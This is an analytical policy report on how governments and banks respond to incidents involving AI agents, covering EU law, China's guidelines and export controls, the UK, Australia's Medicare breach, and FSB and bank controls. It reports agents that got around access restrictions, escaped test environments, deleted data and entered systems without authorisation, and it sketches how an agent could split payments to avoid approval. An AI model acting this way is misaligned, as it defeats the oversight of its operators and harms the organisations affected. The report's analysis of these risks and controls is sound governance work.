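The AI Act may also cover models that a developer's own staff use for real work. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), Recital 97 exempts purely internal use only if three conditions are met: the use isn't essential to a product or service for others, it doesn't affect people's rights, and the model poses no systemic risk. A frontier model would normally fail the last condition. Apollo Research, which studies AI safety, also argues that the Act can apply once a developer deploys a system internally, though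 it accepts that the Act doesn't cover training and experiments before that point. If this reading is right, the Act could cover an agent that writes code inside an AI company even if no customer can buy it. However, a recital only helps to interpret a law and can't create a duty on its own.

The narrow reading seems right for a model that never reaches European customers or serious internal use. It protects OpenAI and Anthropic less than it might seem, because both sell many other models in Europe. It also creates a strange incentive, since a developer whose unreleased model caused damage could scrap the model and then argue that the Act no longer mattered. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that providers can say they have fixed the issue or moved to another model. He thinks the more important question is which powers could prevent the next incident.

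The dates of the incidents may cause as much trouble as the definitions. The RubyGems incident, the Hugging Face break-in and the intrusions Anthropic disclosed in July all happened before 2 August 2026. The duties on models already applied, but the Commission couldn't yet fine anyone for breaching them, and the companies would surely object to a retroactive penalty. The Commission would have a stronger case against failures that continued after that date, such as an overdue report or an incomplete answer to its questions.

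### Limits available now and limits that need new law

If a model is on the EU market, the Commission already has considerable power over how its developer tests and secures it, but much less over how people use agents every day.

| Limit | Available in December 2026? | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and outside testing | Yes, for the most capable models | Doubt about models never sold in Europe |
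| No internet access during risky tests | Yes, as a binding commitment or after an evaluation | The same doubt |
| Withdrawal of a model from the EU market | Yes | Cost to European users |
| Human oversight of agents in hiring or credit | No | Duties start in December 2027 |
| Human approval of an agent's purchases | No | The Digital Fairness Act is still a proposal |
| A cap on consecutive actions for all agents | No | Nobody has proposed such a law |

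Withdrawing a model, the Commission's strongest measure, doesn't suit the summer's incidents very well. European customers would lose the model and every agent that other companies had built on it, but OpenAI could keep testing it in California. A binding promise about test environments would do more to prevent another break-in and would cost businesses less. Pandit suggests that regulators could require limits on internet access until a provider has solved its safety problems.

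The Commission also can't easily turn its powers over models into a general approval rule. It might get a developer to require human confirmation before an agent uses a dangerous hacking tool, because a large cyberattack could be a systemic risk. A mistaken printer order or the deletion of one company's database wouldn't qualify as a systemic risk. The high-risk list wouldn't help much either, because the Commission can add uses without a new act only in areas already on the list, and shopping isn't one of them.

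New legislation would also be the clearest way to settle whether the Act covers unreleased models. The four members of Parliament want to close that gap and regret that the EU dropped plans for specific liability rules for AI providers. Existing product-liability law may leave developers with a defence. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, points out that manufacturers can argue that a product left their control against their will. A court would then have to decide how much the developer should have done to prevent this.

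National governments have some room to act on their own. Data-protection authorities can stop an agent from mishandling personal data, as Italy's did with ChatGPT. EU privacy law also gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that seriously affect them. Under Article 2(11) of the AI Act, member states may adopt stricter rules to protect workers when employers use AI. A national parliament could therefore require a manager to approve an agent's decisions about shifts or dismissals.

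## China, the United Kingdom and Australia, and a comparison of the five systems

In March 2026, four months before the break-in at Hugging Face, Chinese authorities warned government offices and the country's largest banks against installing a popular AI agent. In May, the government published a plan to use agents in almost every part of the economy. Britain relies on regulators whose powers were not designed for agents. Australia is preparing a new law because an OpenAI agent got into a government health portal in June.

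### China

#### OpenClaw in state offices

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent created by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger. People install it on their computers and can give it access to their files, email and other programs. It spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026, and complaints soon followed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Platform Economy Is an AI Deployment Engine* mentions "lobster victims", users whose agents deleted documents or disobeyed orders.

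According to Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026), government agencies and state-owned companies then received notices warning them against installing OpenClaw on office devices. Some had to report existing installations to their superiors for checks and possible removal. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), which carries the same reporting, adds that some employees couldn't install it even on personal phones that used the company's network. The reporting relies on unnamed sources, so it is unclear how many organisations faced a ban and how many only got a warning.

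Officials also issued public warnings. The national cyber emergency team warned that OpenClaw might misunderstand its user and "completely delete important information such as emails and core production data", as quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). PocketOS lost its database in much the same way in April. The central bank also warned about AI in finance, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*.

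This restriction covered one product and applied mostly to state bodies. It didn't require a new law, because the state was instructing its own offices and companies. The internet regulator had already urged lower-level governments to use the same AI systems as their superiors, in a guide that CSET translated as *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application*.

#### The guidelines of May 2026

On 8 May, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, issued guidelines on agents together with the national planning agency and the industry ministry. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) gives the official summary, and Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* has a full English translation.

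The guidelines call for clear boundaries between decisions that only the user may take, decisions that an agent may take with the user's authorisation, and decisions that it may take by itself. In every case, the user has a right to know what the agent is doing and has the final say. These categories outline a general approval rule for agents, but the guidelines don't assign any particular decision to a category, so it is unclear whether a shopping agent could pay for a printer without asking.

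In sensitive sectors, the CAC and the relevant regulators would decide where companies may use agents and could require registration, testing and recalls. For office work and entertainment, the guidelines rely mainly on self-assessment, online platforms and industry rules.

The guidelines restrict very little so far. They are full of verbs such as "explore" and "study", and they contain no penalties or deadlines. They also support an earlier government target of more than 70% adoption of agents, smart devices and similar applications by 2027. The 19 uses they promote include factory scheduling, court paperwork and, under healthcare, managing medical records.

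Geopolitechs sums up the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". It also reports that many Chinese experts consider American fears of runaway agents overstated, because people can always limit an agent's computing power, credit and access. The Hugging Face break-in two months later weakens that argument, because OpenAI had restricted its agents' access and the agents got around the restrictions.

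China has added few binding limits on agents at home since then. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that a new version of the country's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September, extends to agents. Earlier versions were non-binding guidance, so this one may be too. In November, 20 organisations including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent signed a voluntary pact on agents. They promised to monitor agents, cut them off when they behave abnormally, and leave users in final control of important matters (Lianhe Zaobao, *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约*, 2026). The pact also commits them to speeding up the use of agents in industry (ChinaTechNews, *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact*, 2026). The May guidelines had already called for industry pacts, so this one isn't necessarily a reaction to the summer's incidents.

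China may adopt a binding law later. *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* notes that the State Council's plan for 2026 called for faster work on AI legislation.

#### Controls on exports

On 16 October, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) counts 14 technologies that would be banned from export and 26 that would need a licence. The list was still a draft, but companies had to start registering exports immediately, which had not happened with any earlier revision. CNews' *Китай ограничит вывоз технологий* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the government might approve the controls before the end of the year.

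Colville explains in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that the draft would ban exports of frontier agents used in highly sensitive areas, such as the military, core government work and critical information infrastructure. Exports of other frontier agents would need a licence. The draft would also ban exports of AI that is especially good at hacking, escaping test environments or copying itself.

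The commerce ministry said the controls were meant to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. But an export ban doesn't put anyone in control of an agent that stays in China. The controls fit an industrial motive at least as well, since foreigners could still pay to use Chinese AI through websites and cloud services while the technology stayed in China. The government had also blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, a Chinese company that makes agents, in April. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* quotes the ministry's promise to exempt technology that is already public and to license many open-source projects automatically.

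#### AI in the national emergency plan

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, among the areas that need monitoring and prevention. China's Emergency Response Law sets out four phases for handling any emergency: prevention, early warning, response and recovery. Guidelines from a national standards committee apply the same phases to generative AI and rank incidents at four levels of severity.

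Zhang and colleagues suggest measures for each phase. Before an emergency, developers would test models for dangerous abilities and agree on safeguards. During an emergency, they could suspend access to a model, including for their own staff, and companies that rent out computing power could cut off the hardware that a runaway system needs to spread. Afterwards, investigators would look for causes without assigning blame.

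These are proposals, and the plan doesn't necessarily give an official the power to order each step. Zhang and colleagues call China's mechanisms for AI emergencies underdeveloped. They are concerned with catastrophes causing at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, so the deletion of a company database would fall far below their threshold. Even so, a Chinese developer would be very unlikely to refuse an order to switch off a model during a declared emergency.

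### The United Kingdom

Britain has no general AI law. Each regulator applies its existing powers to AI in its own field, and several of them could restrict an agent.

The data-protection regulator probably has the widest reach, because most agents handle personal data. It can order an organisation to stop using such data in a particular way, and in urgent cases the order can take effect after 24 hours. In October 2023, it threatened to stop Snap from offering its My AI chatbot to British users, then closed the case the following year after Snap assessed the risks more thoroughly. The regulator's voluntary arrangement with Meta over Muse also relies on both pressure and cooperation.

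The UK's Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue for breaking consumer law, without going to court first. It could act if a shopping agent misled its users. The UK medicines regulator can take unsafe medical software off the market, but only if the software counts as a medical device, which an agent that just files records probably doesn't. Inshe.tv reports that the UK financial regulator is preparing rules to give each agent in finance a defined identity and limits. The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models but can't order a developer to do anything.

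This leaves some gaps. If a programming agent deleted a factory's design files, and no personal data or consumers were involved, none of these regulators would have an obvious reason to step in. It is also unclear who could restrict a developer whose models escaped from a test environment in London.

On 14 September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. A week earlier, a government update on AI had listed no bill on frontier models. A single regulator could close the gaps, but it would need years to learn what existing regulators know about hospitals or banks. The committee can only make recommendations, so the proposal will go ahead only if ministers change their minds.

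### Australia

#### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent collecting data on public medical spending gained unauthorised access to the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent visited three government websites and opened private files containing general Medicare data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

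The delay in reporting the breach angered the government more than the damage did. OpenAI noticed the breach in August but didn't report it until September, when it emailed a low-level public inbox. A week earlier, the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive and received no formal notice of the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) refers to emails and texts that reveal delays among officials in Canberra too.

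Before the breach became public, the Australian Government planned to build on existing laws. By 25 September, ministers were considering law enforcement action and new AI laws from 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026).

#### New duties, but no suspension

On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid government review. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* lists compulsory incident reporting and possible changes to criminal law as the main recommendations. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that a new regulator could fine companies that break safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly. The government plans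 to introduce a bill next year.

The review also suggested a crime of "failure to prevent". A company would be guilty if its model did harm that the company hadn't taken reasonable steps to prevent. Prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that the company or the agent intended the harm, which is a problem for prosecutors in the United States. But courts would have to decide which steps are reasonable, and until they did, a cautious developer might reduce its agents' autonomy.

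Companies that report promptly would get some protection from penalties. This could encourage more reporting, although a careless company might escape punishment just by reporting quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic both told a parliamentary inquiry in October that they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents.

According to HeadTopics, the agent broke no current law, but nobody has tested this claim. The federal police told the inquiry that they hadn't opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Albanese didn't directly answer a journalist who asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it hadn't technically broken the law.

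None of these accounts mentions a suspension of agents, in government offices or elsewhere. Several government websites did go offline in October, but because their operators needed to repair flaws in a common programming language, which researchers had found using AI. The government hasn't published the full review, so some agencies may have restricted agents without announcing it.

Australia's response was large for an incident whose direct effects Albanese called minor. One likely reason is that the government was the victim and learned about the breach late. Another is that national AI standards were already due by the end of the year, so officials could add a reporting duty to them, as Kingdon's theory would predict. The Australian Government says it has also been considering changes to consumer law to deal with shopping agents, but that work is separate from the Medicare breach.

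### The same failure in five systems

Suppose a company sells hospitals an agent that tidies up patient records. Hospitals in the United States, Germany, China, Britain and Australia use it. An update makes the agent mistake current records for duplicates, and over one weekend it deletes thousands of them, along with every backup it can reach. Hospitals cancel operations, but no deaths are reported at first. The Chinese version runs on a Chinese model, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer theirs in China. Since the same failure occurred with two different models, investigators soon suspect the company's own software.

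The hospitals would probably switch off the agent themselves within hours, and the company would withdraw the update. The table shows which authority might act first. The legal powers it lists exist today, but its entries on which authority might act first, how quickly and how broadly are inferences from those powers and from earlier cases.

| System | Who might act first | Legal basis | Likely speed | Likely breadth |
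|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A state attorney general or the Federal Trade Commission, through a court | Consumer-protection law | Days to weeks | Targeted: one company |
| European Union | A data-protection authority in Germany | EU privacy law | Days | Targeted: one product, at first in one country |
| China | Health authorities, with the CAC | State control of public hospitals; cybersecurity law | Hours to days | Targeted: one product, or possibly all records agents in public hospitals |
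| United Kingdom | The public health service, then the data-protection regulator | Control of its own systems; data-protection law | Hours; at least a day for a regulator's order | Targeted: one product |
| Australia | State health departments | Control of public hospitals | Hours to days | Targeted: one product |

The American government would probably take the longest to reach every hospital. It could switch off the agent in the hospitals it runs for military veterans, but most others are private or belong to local governments. Congress has largely excluded software for hospital administration and patient records from the definition of a medical device, so the medical-device regulator might have no role. The health department could investigate whether hospitals had kept proper backups, but such investigations usually take months or longer.

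In Germany, the hospitals would have to report the deletion within 72 hours of discovering it. EU privacy law treats the accidental destruction of personal data as a breach even if nobody stole it. A data-protection authority could then temporarily ban hospitals from using the agent to process patient data. Italy took 10 days to act against ChatGPT after the leak, and cancelled operations would be a stronger reason to act quickly. Authorities in other EU countries might follow, as aviation regulators did in grounding the 737 MAX. The AI Act would be less useful, because its oversight duties don't apply yet and the fault isn't in a general-purpose model.

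British law on personal data is still close to the EU's, so the hospitals would face the same 72-hour deadline. England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run separate health services, and each could take the agent offline without waiting for a regulator.

Australia's states run its public hospitals, which federal privacy law generally doesn't cover. However, a federal law on critical infrastructure lets the government give directions to hospitals with intensive-care units in a serious incident, as a last resort. The planned AI regulator might later penalise the company, but it doesn't exist yet.

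Chinese officials could treat the agent as they treated OpenClaw, with a notice to every public hospital. They might go further and tell hospitals to remove all agents that can alter patient records, at least until someone has checked them. That would be broader than the other four responses, but still a targeted restriction in one sector. Government guidelines encourage hospitals to use agents for records, so the government would have a reason to keep the pause short.

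A few changes to the story would make broader limits more likely. If the fault were in an American model instead of the company's software, it could affect thousands of other products, and the European Commission might ask the developer to restrict the model throughout the EU. If patients died, a government might suspend every agent that can delete hospital records. A second failure at another company would be even worse for the industry, because officials could no longer blame one bad update. Even then, a limit on all agents, including those that buy printers, would be hard to justify in any of the five systems.

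### Why the responses would differ

Legal power best explains the differences in speed. Whether the government owns the hospitals matters more here than whether it has a law written for AI. A regulator needs a legal ground to act and may have to defend it in court, while an owner can switch off a product without proving that anyone broke the law. The OpenClaw notices worked the same way. The government loses this advantage when the agent belongs to a private company or runs on someone's home computer.

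Industrial interest helps explain what governments leave unregulated. China wants agents throughout its economy and has kept its strictest limits for state offices and proposed exports. The United States is home to most of the leading developers, and the White House prefers a voluntary accord. Australia has no comparable developer, so strict duties on model makers would mostly burden foreign companies. But this explanation has exceptions. California regulates OpenAI and Anthropic even though both are based there, and the EU postponed its oversight rules despite having few leading developers. Australia also has reason to avoid strict duties, because it wants data centres and good relations with Washington.

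Political control affects how easily a government can impose a limit and how easily anyone can reverse it. An American company can sue, lobby Congress or wait for an election. A court in Rome annulled the fine against OpenAI three years after the block on ChatGPT. A Chinese company is far less able to resist an order from Beijing. The Chinese government is also an investor, supplier and customer in the AI industry it regulates, according to research that Zhang and colleagues cite. It can therefore ban an agent from its own offices and promote agents everywhere else with little public argument.

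The same political priorities could make China react differently to different failures. Zhang and colleagues cite an analysis by the Asia Society, an American policy organisation, which concludes that the Chinese government's main concern with AI is controlling information. If that is right, China might respond faster and more harshly to an agent that spread forbidden political material than to one that deleted hospital records, though no public case has tested this.

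Five systems are too few to separate these explanations properly. China has strong political control, a large AI industry and mostly public hospitals, so any of the three could account for a quick and narrow response there.

### How a company might sell in all five

A company that sells the records agent in all five places could write separate rules for each or build one cautious version for all of them. For the most dangerous actions, one version is probably cheaper. If the agent makes 10,000 tool calls a day in one hospital and 0.8% of them are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, staff would have to confirm 80 actions a day, which would take 40 minutes at 30 seconds each. An agent whose job is to delete duplicates would need many more confirmations, so the company might instead move deleted records to a store that the agent can't reach and keep them there for a month. The agent could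 then work without interruption, and staff could restore wrongly deleted records during that month. Privacy rules might limit how long the company could keep the records.

The company would also want a separate off switch for each country and each customer. Without one, it might have to withdraw the agent from every hospital in the world to comply with an order from a single German state. OpenAI was able to block users in Italy and leave ChatGPT running elsewhere. A switch for the deletion function alone would be even better, because the hospital could keep using the agent to search for records.

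Incident reporting is harder to standardise. Zhang and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice gives developers of the most capable models two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. California requires a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. China's rules on cybersecurity incidents give operators of the most important systems as little as one hour. Australia hasn't set its deadline yet. These duties fall on different organisations, including model developers and hospitals, so the company would mainly need to give its customers accurate information quickly. It could prepare a short first notice for the earliest deadline and correct it later, although a wrong first report can do lasting damage, as it did to Cruise.

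China would need its own version in any case, with a Chinese model and probably Chinese servers. If the export controls take effect, a Chinese company would face restrictions on using its model abroad. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that running a covered model abroad would count as an export, though a company that owns the foreign servers might get an automatic licence. If Beijing treats hospitals as critical information infrastructure, it might ban the export of frontier agents designed for hospitals. A small company from any of the five places may find it most practical to sell in only four of them, or to leave out the agent's ability to delete records.

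## Limits on agents in banking and finance

The limits on agents that followed the incidents of 2026 are best documented in finance. In October, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, strengthened its advice on supervising AI agents. In November, Reuters reported that several American banks had tightened the controls on their own agents. Neither step needed a new law. Banks also keep outside agents out of customers' accounts, but that policy is older, and banks may have other reasons for it.

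### The Board's draft and final text

The FSB published its draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), on 10 June, a month before the break-in at Hugging Face. The draft sets out 12 practices for banks, insurers and other financial institutions, including human oversight. A person might approve every decision, which could suit health-insurance claims, where accuracy matters more than speed. With a customer-service chatbot, a person might step in only when a customer gets frustrated. For highly autonomous agents, people would decide how much autonomy an agent gets and set its limits.

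The draft already contained approval rules for agents. An institution could require a person's approval for high-risk actions and for any step outside the agent's original task. It could require one or two people to approve transactions above a certain value. It could also keep agents out of payment systems, so that an agent prepares a payment and a person sends it.

The final text appeared on 15 October. A Reuters report carried by CNA describes three changes to the advice on agents:

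| Subject | June draft | October final text |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Institutions could list the actions that need a person's approval | Firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval |
| Higher-risk uses | Oversight should suit the risk, autonomy and complexity of each use | More intensive human oversight is critical |
| Comparison with staff | Adapt personnel controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees" | Recognise that agents don't reason like humans |

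The October text therefore strengthened an existing approval rule. In June, the rule was one of many steps an institution might take. By October, the FSB was telling firms to decide in advance what should make an agent stop and ask for approval.

A bank might let an agent pay known suppliers by itself but require approval for any payment above €10,000. The June draft left the amount to each institution. An agent with a €30,000 invoice and an instruction to finish quickly could avoid the approval step by splitting the invoice into four payments of €7,500. The bank would also need to require approval when the total paid to one supplier in a day exceeds a set amount, and probably for any payment to a supplier it has never paid before.

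Approval also achieves little if the person doesn't read what the agent proposes. The draft advises institutions to investigate cases where staff approve everything an agent recommends. But the approval rate is a poor measure of how carefully staff check. If an agent gets one payment in 200 wrong, a clerk who catches every error still approves 99.5% of its payments, close to the 100% approved by a clerk who checks nothing. A bank could learn more by adding ten deliberately wrong payments to the queue and counting how many the clerk catches.

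The comparison with employees was somewhat useful, because a bank knows how to give a new clerk a login, a spending limit and a supervisor. But a clerk also has common sense and a job to lose, so she won't delete customer complaints when her manager tells her to clear a backlog of them. An agent given the same instruction might. The final text warns that agents "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways". It also notes that agents' actions and abilities can change when they gain new tools or receive new prompts, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). A bank might therefore have to retest an agent after connecting it to the email system.

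None of this guidance is binding. The June draft calls the practices a "menu" and says it is not intended to set an international standard. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the final practices are also voluntary, and that small institutions and low-risk uses may need fewer safeguards. National supervisors could still put some pressure on banks, though much less than a law would, by using the text when they ask how a bank controls its agents. A bank without approval triggers would then need a good explanation.

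### What the break-in contributed

The FSB attributed the October changes to feedback on the draft, growing interest in agents among financial institutions, and the distinct risks and controls that agents involve. Reuters mentions the break-in at Hugging Face as background, but the FSB did not give it as a reason.

The timetable doesn't suggest that the break-in influenced the final report either. In its June press release, the FSB (2026) had already promised that report for October. Comments were due by 22 July, the day after OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. The Global Financial Markets Association, or GFMA (2026), dated its response 21 July. Most of the feedback is very unlikely to have taken the announcement into account. But the FSB had another 12 weeks to revise the text, and its members surely saw the news.

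Regulators were also worried before July. Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption* links the June draft to concern about cybersecurity, prompted partly by Anthropic's announcement of Mythos. In a survey cited in TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026), 52% of financial-sector respondents said they were actively adopting agents. More than half of them were only running pilots, but even pilots give regulators a reason to write clearer advice.

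The FSB also had evidence from within finance. Its final report includes a test at a large life insurer, where people could manipulate AI agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. The test revealed a weakness but does not show that customers lost anything. It is still more directly relevant to banks than the attack on Hugging Face.

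In late August, the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central-bank governors about the threat from advanced AI. Borsa Italiana's *Fsb* describes this threat as cyberattacks and disruption that could spread through shared suppliers, rather than mistakes by banks' own agents. The break-in may have made it easier for the FSB's members to agree on firmer wording. But the draft, the publication date and most of the reasons for the changes were in place before anyone knew that OpenAI's models were involved, so the FSB would probably have published something similar anyway.

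### What American banks did with their own agents

The link to the break-in is stronger for the banks. On 23 November, Reuters reported that several large and mid-sized American banks were tightening controls on their internal agents in reaction to the OpenAI incidents. Some had set up teams to study how the models got around their restrictions and whether the bank's own systems had similar weaknesses. BNN Bloomberg's *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) and the Hindustan Times both carried the report, which relies mostly on unnamed people in banking and the wider industry. The number of people behind each claim varies:

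| Control | What the banks are doing | Number of sources |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Limiting what agents can reach, for example by separating them from critical systems | Four |
| Shutdown switches | Reviewing ways to disconnect a faulty or compromised agent | Four |
| Evidence and security | Keeping passwords, activity records and security controls more firmly apart from agents | Three |
| Credentials | Giving agents fewer, and limiting the activities and systems they cover | Two |
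| Testing | Keeping test environments isolated from daily operations | Two |
| Running time | Limiting how long an agent can keep working | One |
| Workload | Limiting how much work an agent can do | One |
| Backup | Testing other ways to do an agent's work if it has to stop | One |

These numbers can't be added together, because the same person may have made several of the claims. Four sources also don't necessarily mean four banks. Still, the evidence that banks have reduced their agents' access is fairly good. The evidence for shorter running times and smaller workloads is much weaker, with only one source for each, although those two controls are the closest to a direct limit on autonomy. The June draft's list of steps for overseeing agents doesn't include a cap on either, so the banks may have gone beyond the FSB's advice.

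A workload cap limits the damage from a repeated mistake. Suppose an agent that sorts loan applications misreads the applicant's income on every form. If it runs all night, it might get 4,000 applications wrong before anyone arrives. With a cap of 200 between checks, a person could notice the mistake after the first 200. The source who described the cap said it also reduces computing costs, so some banks might have introduced it without any incident.

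Restricting credentials responds more directly to what happened in July, when the agents used login details they had found on the public internet. But an agent could still use a bank employee's password, and four sources said that banks were studying how to detect this. If an agent uses a clerk's password to open 500 customer files in a minute, and the bank's records name only the clerk, investigators may waste hours questioning the clerk. One source said that banks therefore also need to record which systems an agent entered, what it did there and whether a person approved it.

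The same source said that banks were treating agents more like employees, five weeks after the FSB had dropped that comparison. The two positions are compatible because the source was talking about credentials, permissions and limits. A bank can set these for an agent much as it would for an employee and still doubt that the agent will understand instructions the way a person would. Another source concluded from the break-in that written instructions alone may not stop an agent from doing something unwanted.

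#### Switching an agent off

The banks were only reviewing shutdown switches in November, and the report doesn't describe any bank using one. Finding a way to shut an agent down is often easier than replacing its work. If a bank stops the agent that looks for fraudulent payments, it has to let payments through unchecked, hold them all, or give the work to people or older software. One source said banks were testing backup processes for fraud detection, loan processing and financial-crime reviews. The brief trading pause that helped end the 2010 flash crash didn't require a substitute, because traders could wait.

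The FSB's June draft allows for shutting an agent down gradually, with people taking over its work, instead of a full stop. For example, a bank might first take away a fraud agent's power to freeze accounts but let it keep flagging suspicious payments. Customers would probably notice very little, as long as the bank had enough staff to review the flags.

#### Precautions without a known loss

Reuters' sources said no bank had suffered an incident of this kind. The banks were responding to someone else's accident, which is an encouraging sign that warning shots can change behaviour. But it is hard to know whether banks have really avoided such incidents, because a bank could miss a small intrusion for months, as Anthropic did, or find one and fix it quietly.

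It is also hard to say how much the banks changed. Three sources said some of the access controls already existed and the banks had tested, reinforced or extended them. The banks were also under pressure to repair software faster because AI tools were finding so many new flaws. That would have been a good reason to restrict access even if OpenAI's agents had stayed in their test environment.

None of the sources described a rule requiring a person to approve everything an agent does. All the major American banks still use agents, in areas such as wealth management and payments. One unnamed source said the break-in had a "chilling effect" on banks' adoption of the latest models, but one source is weak support for a claim about a whole industry.

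### Outside agents in customers' accounts

American banks were already blocking outside agents from working and making transactions in customers' accounts before they tightened controls on their own agents. The July break-in therefore didn't cause the blocks, but it gave banks a new argument for keeping them. On JPMorgan's third-quarter earnings call, chief executive Jamie Dimon said that letting in "just any outside agent" would be too risky for clients and the bank.

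The security argument is serious. Suppose a customer gives a shopping agent her bank password so it can pay for a printer. The bank sees a correct password and can't easily tell whether the customer, her agent or a thief has logged in. A fraudster might also use prompt injection to make the agent send money elsewhere. The customer would demand a refund, and the bank might have to pay for the mistake of an agent it hadn't chosen or tested.

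The blocks may also protect the banks' hold on their customers. An outside agent that can read an account can see what the customer earns, spends and owes, which is valuable to anyone who wants to sell her a loan. It could also move her savings to a bank that pays more interest. If she keeps $20,000 in an account that pays 0.1% and another bank offers 4%, moving the money would earn her $780 more a year. Most people never make the switch, but an agent would. Her bank would then lose a cheap source of funds, even if the agent were perfectly safe.

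Reuters doesn't report this motive, and banks are unlikely to admit to it. But in 2025 JPMorgan told the companies that fetch customer data for other financial apps that they would have to pay for access. One way to tell the two motives apart is to see how banks treat agents that are demonstrably safe. A bank worried only about security could publish a test and allow the agents that pass, or let agents read an account but not move money. If it did neither, its customers could reasonably suspect that it was protecting its business. Dimon's wording doesn't rule out approved agents.

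Any account of the incidents' effects therefore needs to separate banks' internal agents from outside ones. A bank that limits its own agent gives up some of the savings it had hoped for, so the limit is fairly good evidence that the bank takes the risk seriously. Blocking someone else's agent costs the bank much less and may even bring in money. The resulting delay mainly affects customers and the companies that make personal agents.

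### Britain's plan for agent identities

Banks would find it easier to admit outside agents if they could recognise them. Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, is reportedly preparing rules on agent identity and limits that could make that possible. The Inshe.tv report is weak evidence for the plan, and it is unclear whether the rules would apply to banks' own agents, customers' agents or both.

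Giving the agent its own identity would help because the bank could distinguish it from the customer. The shopping agent would log in under its own name, with a record of who runs it and what the customer has allowed, such as payments of up to £300 a month to shops in Britain. The bank could refuse anything else. If the agent misbehaved, the bank could cancel its access without locking the customer out of her account. After a loss, the bank would know which company to contact.

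The FSB's June draft similarly recommends that institutions assign an identifier to each of their agents and document it. A British rule could make this mandatory. Unlike the European Union's proposed approval rule for shopping agents, it would cover financial services. Such a rule might help makers of personal agents, since a bank would find it harder to turn away an agent that had an official identity and stayed within its limits.

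The regulator was already studying AI in finance before the break-in. On 10 June, the same day as the FSB's draft, it published a paper on how new technologies could reshape financial services, with three scenarios called "personalised intelligence", "synthetic (in)security" and "programmable finance". Mondaq notes that the paper is neither guidance nor a set of predictions, so firms don't have to act on it. Any identity rules would presumably go through a public consultation first, which usually takes months.

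British banks and authorities are also rehearsing for failures. A joint forum keeps a library of severe but plausible emergencies that firms can practise responding to, according to the FSB's draft. The 2026 edition includes a scenario in which a criminal uses AI agents to get past a bank's internal controls, create staff accounts and steal data and money through them. Although the agents in that exercise belong to an attacker, a bank that learns to spot false staff accounts is also better prepared if one of its own agents goes wrong.

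### Private limits before public ones

The American banks tightened their controls within about four months of OpenAI's announcement. By then, Congress had passed none of its bills on agents, and the European Commission had sent questions. At least in this sector, the first limits after a major incident came from the companies using the agents.

Banks are unusual among companies that deploy agents because supervisors already inspect them, the law requires them to keep records and protect accounts, and they have departments dedicated to controlling access. Two of Reuters' sources said that banks were bringing agents into their existing identity and access programmes. Banks chose the new limits themselves, but the systems they had built under decades of public rules made the limits easy to carry out. A small online shop with the same worries about its agents would have to build its controls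 almost from scratch, and it might not set any limits.

Limits that banks adopt voluntarily could help a law pass. A bank that already keeps inventories and logs of its agents would have little reason to oppose the proposed Stop Rogue AI Act, and might even welcome a rule that imposes the same costs on smaller competitors. Legislators would also have a working example to copy. But the banks' precautions could just as easily weaken the case for a law, because a senator who dislikes regulation could point out that the industry acted on its own and no bank was harmed.

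Outsiders also can't check whether the banks' new limits are strict or still in force, because Reuters doesn't name the banks that shortened their agents' running times or say what the limits are. If a rival's agents work all night without trouble and process loans a day faster, a bank with a two-hour limit can raise it to ten hours without telling anyone.

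## How much adoption would slow, and which uses would wait longest

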